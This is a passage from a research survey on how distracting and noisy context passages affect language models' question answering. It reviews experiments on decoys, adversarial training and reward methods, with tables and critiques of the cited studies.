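A distracting document in these experiments is simply one that a search system ranked highly, and some such documents are much more tempting than others. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) proposes a way to measure this. The model receives a question $q$ with one irrelevant passage $p$, and an instruction to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that it answers anyway:

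$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

Suppose the question is who directed *The Salt Road*. A ferry timetable might score 0.02, and a paragraph about Mara Lindqvist's prize for the film might score 0.4 (both numbers are invented). Noise, like the timetable, is then at the low end of a scale, and distractors, like the paragraph about the prize, are at the high end.

A model might also answer from memory without using the passage. *The Distracting Effect* therefore uses the measure only to rank passages for the same question, because a tendency to answer from memory should affect them all about equally.

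The measure of distracting effect leaves out the correct evidence, which most adversarial questions include. In MisleadQA, true but out-of-scope contexts rarely changed an answer when the correct evidence was also present. A passage with a high distracting effect may therefore do little harm in a prompt that also names the director.

Other results suggest that harm increases gradually with relatedness. In GSM-IC, a set of school problems with one irrelevant sentence added to each, on-topic sentences lowered accuracy more than off-topic ones. *Lost in the Noise* sorted its added texts into five groups by their similarity to the question and found that as similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning. But the five groups combine random documents, chat and hard negatives. The most similar group presumably consists mostly of hard negatives, so the trend may only reflect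 the difference between hard negatives and the other two types of text.

### Plausible wrong answers that BERT mostly ignored

An older experiment shows that a plausible wrong answer can do almost no harm if the model can detect that the text is about something else. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) gave BERT sentences with a missing word, such as a person's place of birth. Before each sentence, they added a passage that answered the same kind of question about somebody else, and so contained a plausible wrong answer. BERT's accuracy fell only from 30.5% to 30.0%.

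The harm from misleading passages depended on the format of the input. BERT's training included predicting whether one piece of text followed another, with a special marker between the two. With the marker, BERT classified only 10 to 14% of the misleading passages as belonging with the question, compared with about 90% or more of the passages that a search system found. When Petroni and colleagues joined the passage and the question without the marker, accuracy fell by 12.4 points. RoBERTa, a similar model that was not trained on this task, was more vulnerable.

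The small average change also hides changes in both directions. On the largest of the three datasets, the misleading passages turned 3.7% of the answers from right to wrong and 3.3% from wrong to right.

Passages about the right person did more harm than passages about somebody else. Petroni and colleagues had another language model write a passage for each question, and these passages were often wrong but on the subject. BERT classified almost all of them as belonging with the question. On questions about places of birth, its accuracy was 16.1% with no passage, 14.5% with a passage about somebody else and 8.5% with a generated one. Some generated passages stated false facts about the right person, so they were false evidence rather than distractors in the strict sense.

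### When each kind does more harm

A meaningful distractor does more harm than noise when the question gives the model little to distinguish the right text from the wrong one. For example, Julia's cookies and Julia's scones differ in one word, and two contracts may contain nearly identical clauses. The extra harm disappears when a unique name identifies the right text, as it did in the chain problems. Writers of adversarial questions should therefore make a competing candidate share as many features as possible with the correct answer, while leaving one difference that a careful reader can use to tell them apart.

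Noise does more harm when there is much more of it, or when it separates information that belongs together. One sentence about a cinema's seats probably won't stop a model from finding the director of *The Salt Road*. Forty pages of cinema listings between the passage and the question might, and so might mixing the passage's sentences with those of nine other film biographies. The biographies also name nine other directors, so some of the harm they do is as distractors.

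## How do the number and likeness of competing candidates matter?

Competing candidates that a model can easily rule out usually do little harm, even when there are many, while a few that closely resemble the correct answer can do a lot of harm. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because most experiments that add candidates also make the text longer, and one added candidates so similar that nobody could tell which was correct.

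### Ten people or one

Kovatchev and colleagues observed anecdotally that distractors seemed to work best when the passage had many other entities of the type the question asked for. For example, they said a "who" question is harder if the passage mentions ten people than if it mentions one.

If a passage names only one person, a model can answer a "who" question just by knowing that the answer is a person. If the passage names ten people, a model that knows only this and picks a name at random is wrong 90% of the time, even with no distractor in the question.

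The remark could therefore mean that extra names make distractors more effective, or only that they stop a shortcut from working. As with salience, asking each question with and without a distractor, in passages with three names and in passages with ten, would help separate the two explanations.

### Three changes that often come together

A passage that names ten people is usually longer than one that names one, and the ten may also have more in common with the correct answer. Length, number and likeness can each change separately, as in these additions to the passage about *The Salt Road*, for the question "Who directed the film?":

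- A page about the weather during filming adds length but no candidates.
- A list of ten extras adds ten candidates, but the word "extras" sets them apart from the director.
- "Erik Strand directed the stage version of *The Salt Road*" adds one candidate, and only the words "stage version" distinguish him from Tomas Varga.

Experiments often change two of these at once. In GSM-DC, for example, problems with more irrelevant facts were also longer.

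### Why the strongest competitor matters

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, derive a limit on how accurate a model can be as the number of competitors grows. They imagine a model that has to find one piece of evidence among $N$ competing items. Each item gets a score, and items with higher scores receive more of the model's attention. The limit is

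$$A_N \le a_0 + (1-a_0)\left[\Phi\left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)\right]^N, \qquad b = \gamma + \tau \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

where the symbols have these meanings:

- $A_N$ is the model's accuracy with $N$ competitors.
- $\rho$ is the share of attention that the evidence needs.
- $a_0$ is the most accurate the model can be when the evidence gets less than that share, for instance by guessing.
- $\gamma$ is the highest score the evidence can get.
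- $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how strongly attention concentrates on the highest scores.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the competitors' scores, which average zero.
- $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a value from a standard normal distribution is below $x$.
- $b$ is the score at which a single competitor takes so much attention that the evidence can't get its share.

If the evidence needs half of the attention, the logarithm is zero and $b$ equals $\gamma$. A competitor then only has to match the evidence's highest possible score.

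The evidence can get enough attention only if every competitor scores below $b$. One competitor does so with probability $\Phi(b/\sigma)$, and since the scores are independent, all $N$ do so with probability $\Phi(b/\sigma)^N$. Whether this happens depends on the highest competing score, which tends to rise as $N$ grows even though the average stays at zero, just as the winning time in a race tends to improve with more runners.

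For an illustration, suppose that the model never succeeds without enough attention on the evidence ($a_0 = 0$), and that $b = 2\sigma$. Each competitor then stays below $b$ with probability 0.977:

| Competitors | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 98% |
| 9 | 81% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 10% |

The rows for 0 and 9 competitors correspond to passages that name one person and ten.

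The formula can be extended slightly to represent likeness by raising the competitors' average score. If nine competitors resemble the evidence more closely, so that their scores average $\sigma$ instead of zero, each stays below $b$ with probability 0.841, and the limit falls from 81% to 21%. About 68 of the original competitors would be needed to lower it as far.

These percentages are upper limits on accuracy, from a theorem that assumes independent, normally distributed scores and a single step in which the model selects its evidence. A real model has many attention heads and layers, so the percentages don't predict how it will do. Even if the assumptions hold, actual accuracy could be much lower.

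Ghaffari and colleagues checked the theorem's assumptions on two small open models and found that the scores didn't fit a normal distribution exactly. They still consider the theorem a useful guide to scale, because the highest scores in Llama 3 8B were within 7% of $\sqrt{2\log N}$, the theory's approximation for large $N$. But that approximation is too high for the values of $N$ they tested. For $N = 100$ it gives 3.03, while the highest of 100 independent standard normal values averages about 2.5. Llama's highest score averaged 2.96, so its strongest competitors were somewhat stronger than the theorem assumes.

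### Decoys that nobody could tell apart

In another experiment, Ghaffari and colleagues hid a sentence with a secret code among fifty others and asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, for the code. They replaced some of the fifty with decoys worded like the true sentence but giving a different code. They ran 15 trials for each number of decoys. Accuracy fell by about a third with one decoy and by two thirds with two.

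This looks like strong evidence that a few similar candidates are enough to mislead a model. But if one sentence gives the secret code as 4821 and another, with the same wording, gives it as 7350, a person can't tell which is correct either. The model's results are close to what it would get by picking one of the codes at random:

| Decoys | Correct answers out of 15 | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
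| 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 35 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.3 |

People couldn't answer these questions, so they aren't adversarial in the sense used here. The steep fall mostly reflects how quickly the chance of guessing correctly drops as the number of options grows.

In a milder version of the experiment, the other sentences gave numbers with a different label, such as "backup code". Gemma found the right code every time, whether there were 20, 50 or 100 of these sentences, and also made no mistakes with up to 400 sentences of unrelated filler. One clear difference in wording was enough for a small model to find the code among a hundred other numbers of the right type, much as unique names kept similar chains from misleading models in CogLoadBench.

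Ghaffari and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on a passage from a novel, with one true fact and several decoys woven into it. The model got all ten trials right when the passage had 100 sentences, and eight out of ten when it had 300, 500 or 1,000. Every wrong answer was one of the decoys. With so few trials, two mistakes could easily be due to chance. Even if the decline were real, it could have been caused by the added length rather than the decoys.

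### Three hundred records

A better test keeps the number of records at 300 and the length at about 20,000 tokens. One question asks for the castle of Stannis Baratheon, a character from *A Song of Ice and Fire*. One record gives the answer, Dragonstone, and Ghaffari and colleagues changed what the other 299 were about. The table gives the number of correct answers, calculated from the published accuracy:

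| The other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated objects | 51 of 51 | 60 of 60 |
| Other kinds of fact about the same fictional world | 36 of 36 | 60 of 60 |
| Castles of other characters, in the same format | 32 of 36 | 58 of 60 |
| Castles of characters with the same surname, in the same format | 32 of 32 | 59 of 60 |

Claude's accuracy fell from 100% to 88.9% when all the records had the same format. This was the only statistically significant drop, and it came from four wrong answers. 35% of the calls to Claude failed because of timeouts and rate limits, and the missing answers might have changed the result. A third model, Gemma 3 12B, returned too few valid answers to be useful.

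Ghaffari and colleagues conclude that a shared format did more harm than similar names. However, the records with similar names had the shared format too, so they should have been at least as hard. Claude's score of 32 out of 32 on those records may be luck, and the researchers didn't directly test the difference between the two conditions. The researchers suggest that the first name was still enough to tell the characters apart, which is plausible. The models may also have remembered some answers, because the characters come from famous books.

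Changing the format also changed the number of competing candidates, since records in the same format contain 299 other castles and records about unrelated objects contain none. The 299 competitors did strikingly little harm, as GPT-4.1 still got 58 of 60 right. In the earlier illustration, where $b = 2\sigma$, they would have limited accuracy to about 0.1%. The formula allows Claude's 88.9% with $a_0 = 0$ only if $b$ is at least $3.4\sigma$. The name in the question evidently gave both models a much bigger advantage than the illustration assumed.

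GPT-4.1 cited the right record even in the two cases where it gave the wrong castle, so it made those mistakes after finding the evidence. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes of that kind.

### Answer options that resemble the correct one

A multiple-choice test can change the likeness of the candidates while keeping their number fixed. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models play characters, gives each question five options, one of which is to decline to answer. One question asks who taught Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*, to play. The factual answer is Mr. Shaibel, the custodian at her orphanage. One wrong option also names Mr. Shaibel but calls him the librarian, and another is the president of the local chess club.

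Han and colleagues measured how close each wrong option was to the correct answer in an embedding space. They compared the 20% of questions with the most similar options to the 20% with the least similar. All six models did worse on the questions with the most similar options. GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.0% on these questions and 80.4% on those with the least similar options. The gap ranged from 1.8 points for Qwen3 to 16.3 for Llama.

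This is consistent with similar options making a question harder, but the two groups contain different questions. Those with similar options may be harder for another reason, such as asking for a small detail instead of a well-known fact. Han and colleagues' generator wrote eight wrong answers per question, four by making small edits to the correct answer and four with a completely different structure. They could have measured the effect of similarity directly by giving a model the same question with each set of four.

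An option that is close to the correct answer in an embedding space is also not necessarily plausible. The librarian option is close largely because it repeats the name and the orphanage. It might tempt someone who remembers only that the teacher worked at the orphanage, but not someone who remembers the basement where the custodian played.

### One distractor or four

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, with zero, one, or four distractors. Chroma is a retrieval company. Retrieval shortens prompts by picking out the text a model needs, so Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that models handle long prompts badly, but it has published its code so that others can check the results.

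In one of its tests, the question asks for the best writing advice that the narrator got from a college classmate. The answer, to write every week, is in a single sentence inside a long collection of essays or research papers. Each of the four distractors gives different advice and changes one condition:

1. The advice came from a college professor.
2. It was the worst advice from the classmate.
3. The classmate was from high school.
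4. The narrator no longer thinks it was the best advice.

These decoys leave the question with a clear answer, unlike the identical ones in the code experiment. They are also close to what a writer of adversarial questions would try to produce, since each fits the question except for one detail.

In Chroma's test, one distractor lowered performance, and four lowered it further. The effect grew as the surrounding text got longer. Chroma published these results as charts without exact figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. The test also used only two questions, one for each kind of surrounding text, so it is weak evidence for general claims about distractors.

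The distractors weren't equally harmful. When the question about writing was hidden in research papers, the second and third distractors appeared most often in the models' wrong answers. If the numbering follows the published list, these are the ones about the worst advice and the advice from high school.

That difference makes it hard to interpret the comparison between one distractor and four. A set of four always includes the one that misleads a given model most, while a distractor used alone is often a weaker one. Four could therefore do more harm on average even if only the strongest mattered, as in the theorem. Comparing all four with the most harmful one alone would show whether the other three add any harm.

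Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 often declined to answer when they were uncertain, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. The scores count both as failures, although only a wrong answer shows that a distractor misled the model.

### Separating likeness from length

Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, kept the length nearly constant. They took 270 questions about long documents such as reports and manuals, and added either two or four other documents. These were either hard negatives, which covered a similar topic without containing the answer, or hard negatives that belonged to other questions. The second kind served as random documents of about the same length. The table gives each model's accuracy:

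| Documents added | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| 2 random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| 2 similar | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| 4 random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| 4 similar | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

Similar documents hurt gpt-5-mini more than random ones did, by 3 points with two documents and 4 points with four. The difference is statistically significant when the two comparisons are combined. The other two models showed no consistent pattern, with differences of two to seven questions.

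Even the clearest effect here is small compared with the drops of around 50 points with hard negatives in *Lost in the Noise*. One reason may be that *MUDDLE* matched documents by topic. Another company's annual report resembles the right one, but it doesn't necessarily contain a figure that could pass for the answer. The company's name in the question may also help the model find the right document, as Stannis's name did.

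Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, changed both the length of the context and the amount of related text. Their related passages came from a keyword search of Wikipedia and didn't contain the answer. They filled the rest of the context with repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, on questions that people had typed into Google allow a simple comparison:

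| Total length | No related passages | About 4,000 tokens of related passages |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| 128,000 tokens | 87.0% | 78.0% |

Making the context 32 times longer with filler lowered the score by only 2 points, which could be due to chance because each score comes from 200 questions. Adding about thirty related passages lowered the score by 6.5 points in the short context and 9 in the long one. Likeness mattered more than length here, and related passages may do slightly more harm in a longer text, as Chroma also found.

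In the paper, accuracy at 128,000 tokens fell from 87.0% to 72.5% as related passages went from none to 10% of the context. It fell further, to 62.0%, when they made up all of it. More than half of the total loss therefore came from the first 10%.

Attention explains why this can happen. Suppose the evidence has a weight of 100, each related passage 50 and each filler passage 1, and the context contains 100 passages besides the evidence. With no related passages, the evidence gets 100/200, or 50%, of the attention. If ten of the 100 passages are related, it gets 100/690, or about 14%, and if all of them are, it gets 2%. The first ten related passages cause most of the loss because the evidence's share is still large when they are added. These weights are invented, but Gao and colleagues estimated that, in Llama, a token in a related passage competed about 340 times as strongly as a filler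 token.

However, the "first drop" is a lot of text. At 128,000 tokens, a tenth of the context is about 100 passages, and the first ten or so lowered Llama's accuracy by only 1.5 points. At 4,000 tokens, where a tenth is about three passages, accuracy didn't fall at all. So the result doesn't show that one or two related passages are enough to cause a wrong answer.

Length did much more harm when the filler was ordinary text. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two places, Llama's accuracy fell from 80.0% at 4,000 tokens to 49.0% at 128,000 when random Wikipedia passages filled the context. Replacing all of these with related passages lowered it only to 48.0%. Random passages about people and places can also contain competing candidates, so length alone may not explain the drop to 49.0%.

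*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) replaced the irrelevant words with whitespace, which contains no candidates, and found that models still did worse as the input got longer, although the drop was smaller. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) kept the length and the task fixed for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that accuracy fell as the density of distractors rose. Input length and competing material can therefore each lower performance even when the other is held fixed.

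The number of extra candidates and the amount of extra text a model can tolerate vary greatly. When Ghaffari and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same 100 HotpotQA questions with different numbers of documents, it answered 66% correctly with about 29 documents and 65% with about 232. Accuracy fell to 57% only at about 3,700 documents (512,000 tokens). Each passage in the contest was a single paragraph, so if the Texas team was right that ten people make a question harder than one does, the reason was probably the extra candidates rather than the extra text.

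## What makes a model resist distractors?

Training a model on distractors helps it resist them, but often only when the new distractors look like the ones in its training data. Rewarding a model for finding the relevant text gives a further, smaller improvement. Letting a model reason before it answers makes it less sensitive to noise, but the evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps it resist distractors.

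### Learning to skip the last sentence

Jia and Liang retrained a reading model on passages altered by AddSent, their program that adds a misleading sentence to the end of a passage. The model then did well on AddSent's test passages, but its F1 fell by more than 30% when they put the misleading sentence at the beginning and changed the fake answers.

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, repeated the experiment with a stronger model and looked for a remedy. This table shows the model's F1 after three kinds of training:

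| Training data | No distractor | Distractor last | Distractor first | Distractor first, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD and varied distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 77.1 |

Moving the distractor sentence to the front of the paragraph lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by almost 28 points, and using new fake answers lowered it by another 5. Like Jia and Liang's model, this one had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and avoid AddSent's fixed fake answers.

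The model trained on AddSent still scored about 10 points higher than the one without that training when the distractor came first. New fake answers cut that lead in half.

The remedy, AddSentDiverse, puts the distractor at a random position and draws each fake answer from real SQuAD answers of the same type. A model trained with these distractors in a fifth of its examples scored about 77 regardless of where the distractor was or which fake answers it contained.

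Varying the position of the distractors in training mattered more than varying their fake answers. A model trained only with distractors at the front scored 79.8 when they were at the front and 60.2 when they came last. A model trained with varied positions but fixed fake answers lost only about 4 points when the fake answers changed. Training with every distractor in the middle worked nearly as well as using random positions, perhaps because passages differ in length, which makes it hard for a model to learn to skip the middle.

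Models of the time had trouble detecting AddSent's swaps of opposites, because opposites occur in similar contexts. Wang and Bansal therefore marked each word in the question or passage that had a synonym or an opposite in the other. They concluded that these marks helped only alongside training on distractors, but on AddSent's test the gain was about 2 points with or without that training.

A third of the final model's remaining errors on AddSent's test were answers taken from the distractor, and nearly two thirds were on questions that the model also got wrong without one. This is an improvement, but every distractor in these tests came from AddSent or a variant of it. The results don't show whether the model would resist a distractor in the question, such as the clause about Lindqvist's prize.

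### Four sentences instead of one

In *Power in Numbers*, Marcus (2024) varied the number of distractors in the training data. GPT-3.5 generated five misleading sentences for each SQuAD question, and Marcus trained versions of ELECTRA-Small, a reading model from 2020, on passages with one to five of these sentences added at the end.

Adding one distractor sentence to the passage lowered the F1 of a model trained without distractors from 83.9 to 29.3. A version trained with one distractor scored 84.2 on passages with one distractor at the end, but only 34.4 with two. With a single distractor at the front, it scored 24.1, worse than the version trained without distractors.

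The versions trained with four or five sentences did much better. They scored above 75 with zero to five sentences at the end and above 70 with two to five at the front, but below 40 with exactly one at the front.

Marcus could not explain this exception. These versions may have learned two shortcuts, ignoring the end of the passage and ignoring any group of sentences that closely resemble each other. Neither shortcut would exclude a single sentence at the front. If so, the extra sentences mostly taught the model another way to recognise the test, and a single sentence in the middle of the passage should also mislead it.

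Some of the added sentences were not proper distractors. One question asks what committees in the Scottish Parliament are like compared to other systems, and the correct answer is "stronger". The added sentence compared those committees to elephants in the African savannah. The comparison is absurd, but it answers the question, so the passage contains two answers. Sentences of this kind, which kept some of the question's nouns, caused 29 of the 100 errors that Marcus examined. Marcus rejected GPT-3.5's output if it had the wrong number of sentences or included the correct answer, and neither check would catch this problem.

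### Training on questions without an answer

SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the passage doesn't answer. Crowdworkers wrote them to look answerable, so the passage usually contains similar wording and a plausible wrong answer. A model that learns to reject those wrong answers might also learn to reject distractors.

Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, tested this idea on three models, using answerable questions and added sentences much like AddSent's. These are the F1 scores with the distractor present:

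| Model | Trained without unanswerable questions | Trained with them | Trained with them and forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

Training on unanswerable questions seemed to make the models worse, because they often labeled a question unanswerable when a distractor was added. RoBERTa switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on 20.5% of the questions and to a wrong answer on only 8.0%. Without this training, it switched to a wrong answer on 24.5%. RoBERTa had therefore learned to reject many distractors, but not to use the sentence with the correct answer instead.

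When Tran and colleagues removed the option of declining, the models also trained on unanswerable questions did 5 to 7 points better than those trained only on answerable ones. They had a similar advantage on most of the five other datasets tried. Forcing an answer is reasonable in a test of adversarial questions, which always have one, but questions in ordinary use may not. F1 also scores a needless "unanswerable" no higher than a wrong name, although users would often prefer being told "unanswerable" to getting a wrong name.

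Tran and colleagues then found a new weakness in the same models. In one example, the question was what choice is typically left independent to maintain a level of abstraction, and the answer was "encoding". They added a sentence with almost the same wording, stating that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent". A reader can dismiss it at once, but sentences like this lowered the models' scores from 78–87 to 21–29 when the models were again allowed to decline to answer.

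In most of the new errors, the models again answered "unanswerable". They seem to have found the sentence most like the question and used it to decide whether the question had an answer. After the training, they still favoured sentences that shared words with the question. The training mainly changed what they did with the sentence they found.

### Do questions that fool a model make better training data?

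Organisers of contests like the Texas team's hoped that adversarial questions would also improve models. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Workers trying to fool a model earned a 15-cent bonus for each success.

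Random assignment matters here because the people who choose to write adversarial questions may differ from other writers. Kaushik and colleagues also trained on equal numbers of questions, so one kind of data couldn't win simply by being larger. The next table gives the F1 of RoBERTa after training on 11,300 questions of each kind:

| Training questions | Tested on questions that fooled BERT | Tested on the study's ordinary questions | Tested on search questions |
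|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 71.2 | 84.8 | 55.1 |
| All attempts to fool BERT (random sample) | 69.8 | 87.8 | 64.9 |
| Ordinary questions | 65.3 | 88.9 | 62.8 |

Training on questions that had fooled BERT improved performance on other such questions but worsened it on questions people had typed into Google. On twelve other datasets, training on adversarial questions usually gave worse results than training on ordinary ones.

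Much of the harm seems to come from keeping only the successful questions. The random sample (middle row) gave nearly the same benefit on questions that fooled BERT, without the large loss on search questions. Successful questions are an unusual selection, and the adversarial questions in general required numerical reasoning more often than the ordinary ones did. The successful questions may also include more faulty ones, as can happen with automatic distractors.

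Mixing the two kinds of training questions avoided some of the loss. When Kaushik and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 23,100 search questions plus the questions that fooled BERT, it scored 80.0 on search questions, compared with 80.5 after training on the search questions alone. On other datasets, the mixture still generally raised scores on adversarial questions and lowered them on other questions.

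These questions were hard for many reasons, and only some contained distractors. The study is therefore better evidence about training on adversarial questions than about distractors in particular.

### Rewarding a model for finding the right text

More recent training methods let a model write out its reasoning and reward it for good responses. *Lost in the Noise* compares several methods on NoisyBench. The training data, NoisyInstruct, combines questions with distractors and with hints, which are passages of useful background that don't state the answer.

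For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with hard negatives in the prompt, the results were as follows. The paper reports harmonic means, so the table also shows ordinary averages calculated from the same eleven scores:

| Method | Harmonic mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.6 | 34.4 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 35.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 25.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the answer | 31.5 | 40.8 |
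| Reinforcement learning, reward for the answer and the helpful text | 33.4 | 42.9 |

Asking the model to search the supplied text before answering barely helped. Three automatic methods for rewriting the prompt or organising its contents also helped little.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given responses, which here contained the helpful text and the answer. *Lost in the Noise* attributes the drop in scores after fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys skills the model already had. The exception among the three models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which improved with hard negatives after fine-tuning, though it improved more with either kind of reinforcement learning.

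In reinforcement learning, the model writes three responses to each prompt, another model judges them, and training makes the better ones more likely. If the reward depends only on the answer, the model gets the same reward for reaching the correct answer by luck or from memory as for finding the evidence.

To earn the additional reward, called the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), the model must copy or paraphrase the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning. A judge compares that part with the hint in the prompt and gives the reward if they match.

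Suppose the prompt contains the passage about *The Salt Road* and asks who directed the film. Three responses might look like this:

| Text the model marks as helpful | Answer | Reward for the answer | RARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tomas Varga directed the film" | Varga | Yes | Yes |
| The sentence about Lindqvist's prize | Varga | Yes | No |
| The sentence about Lindqvist's prize | Lindqvist | No | No |

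The reward for the answer treats the first two responses alike, while RARE favours the one that used the right sentence. It can also teach the model something when all three answers are correct, because the responses may still differ in what they cite. (The real hints are less direct than the sentence about Varga, since they can't contain the answer.)

During training, RARE reduced the share of responses whose reasoning followed a distractor. With hard negatives, it raised scores modestly, by about 2 points over the answer reward alone, and improved results on seven of the eleven datasets. On MuSiQue, which depends heavily on finding the right text, the score was slightly lower with RARE.

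The paper reports a much larger gain from RARE with random documents, from 38.1 to 55.5. But the 55.5 appears to be a mistake, because the eleven scores in that row have a harmonic mean of about 44.7.

The untrained model's baseline score is also uncertain. The paper names only one Qwen3 model of this size for its main tests and its training, yet the untrained model scored 32.7 with hard negatives in the main results and 24.6 in the training experiments. On AIME25, a competition mathematics test, the scores were 59.3 and 14.4. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the training experiments may have used another version of the model or allowed it much less reasoning. The comparison between training methods is still informative, but the trained model's 33.4 is hardly better than the 32.7 that the untrained model scored in the main results.

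A larger Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters, gained less from training. Its harmonic mean with hard negatives rose from 41.6 to 42.3 when it was trained with a reward for the answer, and to 44.4 with RARE. Among Qwen3 models without this training, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger ones generally resisted added text better, but resistance improved little beyond 8 billion.

The training prompts were at most 4,096 tokens long, while most of the distracting texts in NoisyBench are longer than 12,000. The benefit of training evidently carried over to much longer prompts. RARE also raised scores on questions without added text.

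RARE needs training examples in which someone has already identified the useful information. Blocking attention heads or removing competing candidates requires similar knowledge when the model is in use. Steering a model's internal activity doesn't require it, but has improved results very little.

### Answers that change while the average doesn't

The models in these training experiments are fairly small and open. *The Illusion of Robustness* tests larger and newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but with noise instead of distractors. The noise was about 10,000 tokens of random-letter words placed before the question. Average accuracy barely changed for most models, but accuracy on individual questions changed more.

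To measure those changes, the researchers had each model answer every question 20 times with the noise and 20 times without. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the share of correct answers to question $i$. The instability over $N$ questions is

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

If noise spoils five reliably correct answers out of 100 and fixes five reliably wrong ones, the instability is 10%.

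A second measure gives the average fall in accuracy on the tenth of the questions that the noise hurt most. Both measures would be above zero even if the noise had no effect, because a model's answers vary between attempts. The researchers estimated this chance variation from the attempts without noise and subtracted it. Here are the results on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects:

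| Model | Accuracy without noise | Average change | Instability | Fall on the worst-hit tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

All five models answered without reasoning first. The noise barely changed Grok's average but lowered its score by 21 points on the most affected tenth of the questions.

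Choosing the worst questions after seeing the results tends to exaggerate the drop, so the researchers also chose them using half the attempts and measured the drop on the other half. GPT-5.4 still dropped 29.0 points and GPT-5.5 dropped 12.0, so selection alone doesn't explain the effect.

The questions affected by noise differed almost completely from one model to another. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00, although each model's own changes were fairly consistent between two halves of its attempts. Noise seems to change whichever answers a particular model gives with little confidence. AddSent's distractors, by contrast, often fooled models they had not targeted, because a distractor exploits a prior that many models share.

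A model's uncertainty about a question weakly predicts how much noise will affect its accuracy. When a model sometimes got a question right and sometimes wrong without noise, its accuracy on that question tended to change more with noise, with a correlation of about 0.2. Uncertainty didn't predict whether the noise would help or hurt, and ambiguous wording predicted neither the size nor the direction of the change.

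GPT-5.4 was unstable when the prompt contained invented words, which are an artificial kind of noise, and also when it contained random webpages or earlier questions and answers. The earlier questions and answers had the largest effect, but as few as ten tokens of invented words changed some answers.

Training can make a model more vulnerable to noise even as it improves the model's benchmark scores. The version of Gemma 4 12B that Google trained as an assistant scored 78.5% on an older set of academic questions, compared with 58.5% for the base version. But on the worst-hit tenth of the questions, noise lowered its accuracy by 40.7 points, compared with 24.5 points for the base version.

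GPT-5.5 was the most consistently stable of the models tested without reasoning, but later models have replaced it. Its results are also weak evidence about meaningful distractors, because the tests used invented words, which don't suggest an answer. The closest evidence comes from *MUDDLE*, where similar documents had a small effect, but a skilled writer of adversarial questions might create more effective distractors.

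### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning before answering can help a model identify passages about the wrong film or year, but it also gives the model more opportunities to use irrelevant information. Experiments have found evidence of both effects.

*Lost in the Noise* generated five answers to each question, ranked them by length and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. Without added text, longer answers were more accurate on some datasets, such as MuSiQue, and less accurate on others, such as the test of social bias. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on every dataset and for every model in the comparison.

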